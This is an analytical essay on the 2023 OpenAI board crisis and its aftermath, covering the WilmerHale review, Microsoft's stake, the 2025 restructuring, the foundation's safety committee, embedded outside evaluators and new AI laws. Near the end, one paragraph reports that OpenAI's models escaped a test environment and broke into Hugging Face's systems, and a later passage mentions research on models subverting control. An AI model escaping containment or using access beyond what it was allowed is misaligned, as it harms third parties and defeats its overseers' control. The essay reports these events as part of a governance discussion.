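The nearest thing to an official finding came from WilmerHale, a law firm that a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

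WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him. They could still have had good reason to, so the finding is not the acquittal people often take it for. WilmerHale also found that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the board's decision and rationales, which confirms that the directors fired him because they had stopped trusting him. The summary does not cover whether their distrust was justified.

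A full report might have settled that, but people involved told the New Yorker that WilmerHale never wrote one and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the investigators cared about the boardroom drama and not about "the history of [Altman's] integrity". Some of the lawyers involved said the review was independent and followed the facts. Taylor called it thorough and said the oral briefings left "no need for a formal written report".

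Altman had helped to pick the people who oversaw the investigation, which made it harder to trust. During the crisis he texted Nadella to propose "bret, larry summers, adam as the board", with Taylor handling the investigation, and that is roughly what happened. This does not show that Taylor or Summers steered the result, and Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But OpenAI asked the public to accept about 800 words on a question of honesty, and without written findings, outsiders cannot check which of the directors' examples the lawyers looked into or what they concluded about them.

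### Candour about safety

WilmerHale also found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This can be reconciled with Toner's third example and the Indian release if the directors were worried about the reliability of the reports reaching them. They could object to being told that a panel had approved features it had not approved, even if they did not think GPT-4 was dangerous.

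Altman's lack of candour, rather than his speed, looks like the cause of his firing. Nothing in Toner's account suggests that the board would have fired him if he had moved just as fast but told the directors plainly which reviews OpenAI had skipped. They might well have fired him even if he had misled them only about the Startup Fund and the campaign against Toner.

Sutskever's distrust of Altman is harder to separate from his concerns about AGI. The New Yorker reported that his doubts about Altman grew as he became convinced that AGI was close, and that he told another director Altman was the wrong person to have "his finger on the button". That is a judgement about character, but its urgency depends on the belief that AGI will arrive soon. Sutskever also thought Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported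 asking her to leave the board, so the two were not simply allies in a safety faction.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. In the deposition he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, and he did not blame Altman for his departure. He co-founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, the same year. The company announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then.

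## What the episode meant for AI safety governance

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, as WilmerHale later confirmed. Altman had offered that power as a reassurance in June 2023, when he told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important. After the board fired him, he was back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted against him to keep a seat. Commentators took the result as evidence on whether an AI company can build its own safeguards and have them hold when a lot of money is at stake.

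### Naughton, Kreps and the editorial

In his Observer column, Naughton thought the conflicts of interest built into OpenAI might matter more than the loss of its leader. Any new chief executive would have inherited them, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity, while the business it controlled needed billions of dollars from investors who expected a return.

Kreps saw the upheaval as a contest over how fast to develop AI. She thought the side that wanted to move fast may have won, and that the AI race would speed up as a result.

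The Guardian's editorial appeared within two days of the deal for Altman's return. It concluded that "cash has had the last word" and that governments must regulate AI. Its argument was the broadest of the three because it implied that no arrangement inside a company would be enough.

On 21 November, before the outcome was known, Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands...* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. It described a fight between an idealistic governance model and the realities of the tech industry, in which the model "appears to have lost". Chatham House, a London think tank that had run a three-month project with OpenAI's support, also said the cause might be simpler, such as personal rivalries or a threatened share sale.

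### Why the firing did not stick

OpenAI's main asset was its staff. When a board fires a chief executive, most employees stay because they need their salaries and have no obvious place to go together. But OpenAI's researchers were among the most sought-after people in the industry, and California does not let employers enforce non-compete agreements, so they could resign and start at a competitor the next day.

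To leave together, OpenAI's staff still needed somewhere to go. Nadella hired Altman and Brockman late on Sunday, and Microsoft offered to take other OpenAI staff too. This made the staff letter a credible threat, because the signatories could follow Altman to a company with the money and computers to carry on the same work.

Employees also had money to lose by staying under the old board. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let them cash out. The leadership ethicist Ann Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, suggested that the employees might be more interested in profit than the board was. That is probably part of the explanation, though many who signed the letter may just have thought the firing was unjust or inexplicable.

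Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI would need more money from them. Thrive, Microsoft, and the venture capital firms Sequoia and Tiger Global pressed for Altman's return. Altman insisted that the directors who had removed him resign. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned down the board's offer to replace him before Shear accepted.

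That left the directors with only the threat of letting OpenAI fall apart. Toner had argued that this could be consistent with the mission. By Monday it no longer made much sense even on her terms, because the staff would have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft and continued its research without the safeguard of a nonprofit above them. So the directors bargained over who would succeed them, and got an investigation and kept D'Angelo's seat in return.

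The New Statesman blamed all this on OpenAI's structure, which gave the "boardroom clerics" authority they could not use in practice. That describes the outcome well. But the magazine also said all four directors were independent and held no shares, which was wrong about Sutskever, an employee with a large stake in the company.

### What Microsoft owned

The Guardian, like many other outlets, reported that Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI. In December 2023 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had quietly clarified that Microsoft held no equity in it, despite having invested $13 billion. Microsoft said much the same, describing its interest as a right to a share of profits. The 49% was probably a share of the capped-profit subsidiary's future profits, which is very valuable but is not ownership in the usual sense.

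Microsoft's power over OpenAI came from supplying the cash and computing power that the company ran on, and from being willing to hire all of its staff. Microsoft had no shareholder rights that would have let it reinstate Altman, but readers who think it owned half the company will assume that it used such rights. The mistake about ownership was easy to make because the contracts were secret.

Nadella used that position to ask for more than Altman's return. Scientific American reported that he demanded changes to the nonprofit's governance while Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman. Within ten days OpenAI had a mostly new board and Microsoft had its observer seat. Skeet thought Microsoft had been the most clear-eyed of everyone involved about protecting its own interests.

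Microsoft got ordinary shares only when OpenAI restructured in 2025. It now owns about 23% of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit does.

### Bad structure or bad execution

There is a good case that the structure was fine and the directors handled the firing badly. They gave the public a one-sentence explanation. They had no successor who would stay loyal, had not prepared Microsoft, and could not tell their own executives what Altman had done. Even Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, was trying to rehire Altman within two days. The board could not keep the support of its main source of evidence, so the structure was not its only problem.

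Skeet defended the decision but criticised almost everyone. She argued that nonprofit directors have a duty to act when they think a chief executive is failing the mission, even if investors dislike it. But she thought Toner should have resigned before publishing a paper about the company she helped oversee, and that Altman had spread himself too thinly across his other ventures. She also pointed out that OpenAI could not do its research without staff or funding, which raises the structural problem again.

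A fuller explanation might well have saved the board. Some of the staff who signed the letter might not have signed if they had known about the safety panel or the Startup Fund, and a few doubters could have weakened a threat that depended on everyone leaving together. But OpenAI's directors also lacked the support that an ordinary board can seek from shareholders after bungling a dismissal. They answered to humanity, which had no votes or money to back them with. They made several mistakes under a structure that left almost no room for error.

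It was also not obvious that different directors would do better. Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission* (2023) said some people were calling the new, all-male board the start of "adult supervision", but doubted whether any board structure could oversee Altman and his devoted, highly paid employees.

### The new board and the safety staff

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. Three women joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) predicted that efforts to "strengthen governance" could remove what remained of the nonprofit and make OpenAI look like a standard technology company.

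Two months later Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI broke up the team they had led, which worked on controlling superhuman AI. The Guardian's technology newsletter, TechScape, covered the departures. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

Leike was in a position to know, and he gave up a very good job to say it. But he was not a neutral judge of how OpenAI spent its resources, since he had lost an argument over them and soon joined Anthropic. A more awkward detail for Kreps's argument is that Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. The departures fit her view that the faster side had won, but the trouble he described may have started before November 2023.

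### Did the race speed up?

Kreps was right about the pace of the AI race, which has clearly accelerated, since the labs in it now want someone else to stop it. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its leaders spoke of AGI having arrived. That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside the company over how far and how fast it could safely go.

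It is unclear how much Altman's return contributed to the race between AI companies. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, was already describing "a race to the bottom" driven by companies' efforts to stay dominant in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. If the board had won, Google and Anthropic would still have been competing, and Microsoft might have hired most of OpenAI's researchers.

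Kreps's account of the two sides is also doubtful. The people who wanted to move quickly won, but there is little evidence that the directors they beat were trying to slow OpenAI down.

### What the nonprofit still controls

Altman later tried to end the nonprofit's control of the business by giving the nonprofit a large block of shares in exchange, but he had to back down. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* explained the revised plan in May 2025. The capped-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors' returns would no longer be capped, but the nonprofit would stay in control.

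OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. At the end of that year, the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140 billion of that was equity. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

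OpenAI's foundation has considerable powers on paper. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, secured 20 concessions before they let the restructuring go ahead. The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to reduce a risk or hold back a model.

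The committee has used this power. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its questions had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back. The old board's decision to fire Altman led to its own removal, so the company's acceptance of these delays is an improvement, at least for decisions smaller than firing him.

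That testimony appears in a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates who opposed the restructuring. The campaigners were looking for faults and found many, mostly in who does the overseeing. Apart from Kolter, every member of the foundation's board also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had promised a second director who would serve only the foundation by late October 2026, but as of September it had not named one. It had instead added to both boards David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The campaigners found no sign that the safety committee had its own staff.

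That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's own staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has said that the safety committee is overseeing its investigation. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Toner and McCauley had much the same difficulty with the release in India.

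Axios thought a board could fire Altman again "in theory", but considered it extremely unlikely because he now had a much tighter hold on the nonprofit's board. The foundation would have to act through a corporate board made up of nearly the same people. A stock market listing could complicate a firing further. OpenAI confidentially filed for one in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers would survive a listing.

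Naughton's argument holds up best here. Over that weekend, the leader mattered far more than the structure, as the some 745 signatures on the staff letter showed. The conflict he pointed to remains three years later. The same people must now consider only humanity's interests when a decision concerns safety, but may consider investors' interests when it does not. OpenAI has not published how it determines which decisions concern safety.

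The editorial's claim about cash needs more qualification, because if money had had the last word, the nonprofit would have lost control in 2025. The attorneys general helped to prevent that. They could do so because OpenAI had started as a charity, which let them enforce the same structure that had failed the directors in 2023.

### Letting outsiders in

The old board's basic weakness was that most of what it knew came from Altman. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let outsiders examine the company for themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

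The arrangements are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working there for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the methods people use to control them. Apollo also won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week visit to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

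On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic, which had offered outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of that. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but he liked the choice of assessors and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily.

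Both points seem fair. An outside team that finds a dangerous model can now warn the public without going through the chief executive, which no one could do in 2022. But Toner's complaint was about what an executive told his directors, and these pilots would not reveal that because the assessors examine models.

### The laws that followed

The editorial called for governments to intervene, and to some extent they have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI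 models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of this would have saved the board in 2023, since it doesn't stop staff from leaving or investors from withholding money. But it might have made the firing less necessary. A company that breaks its own published framework now risks a penalty in California, so the state, as well as the board, could act on a skipped safety review.

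Companies write the frameworks themselves, which is the weak point. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI published a new one in May 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules, and that it promises less than the company's older, voluntary framework. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The older one also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The new one applies mostly to models released to customers, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

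### The Guardian looks back

Guardian writers returned to the episode in spring 2026, when the New Yorker's investigation and then the Musk trial put Altman's honesty back in the news. Four days before the verdict, the Guardian published *The Elon Musk v Sam Altman Battle Is a Distraction* (2026) by Karen Hao, who had co-written the Atlantic's 2023 article on OpenAI's internal divisions. Hao argued that fixating on whether Altman was untrustworthy, or Musk even more so, drew attention away from a deeper problem, the "imperial" drive to build ever larger AI systems. She believed this drive was pulling money and talent away from safety and other kinds of research and into enormous infrastructure projects that do serious social and environmental harm.

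Hao is closer to Naughton than to those who thought the affair was about one man, but she goes further, since even a better-designed board would not satisfy her. She understates how much honesty matters. OpenAI's safety committee depends on what executives choose to tell it, just as the old board did, and it is hard to see how anyone could oversee the company's expansion without accurate information. Still, candour alone might not have limited that expansion, because a chief executive could have told the old board everything and then raised another ten billion dollars for data centres.
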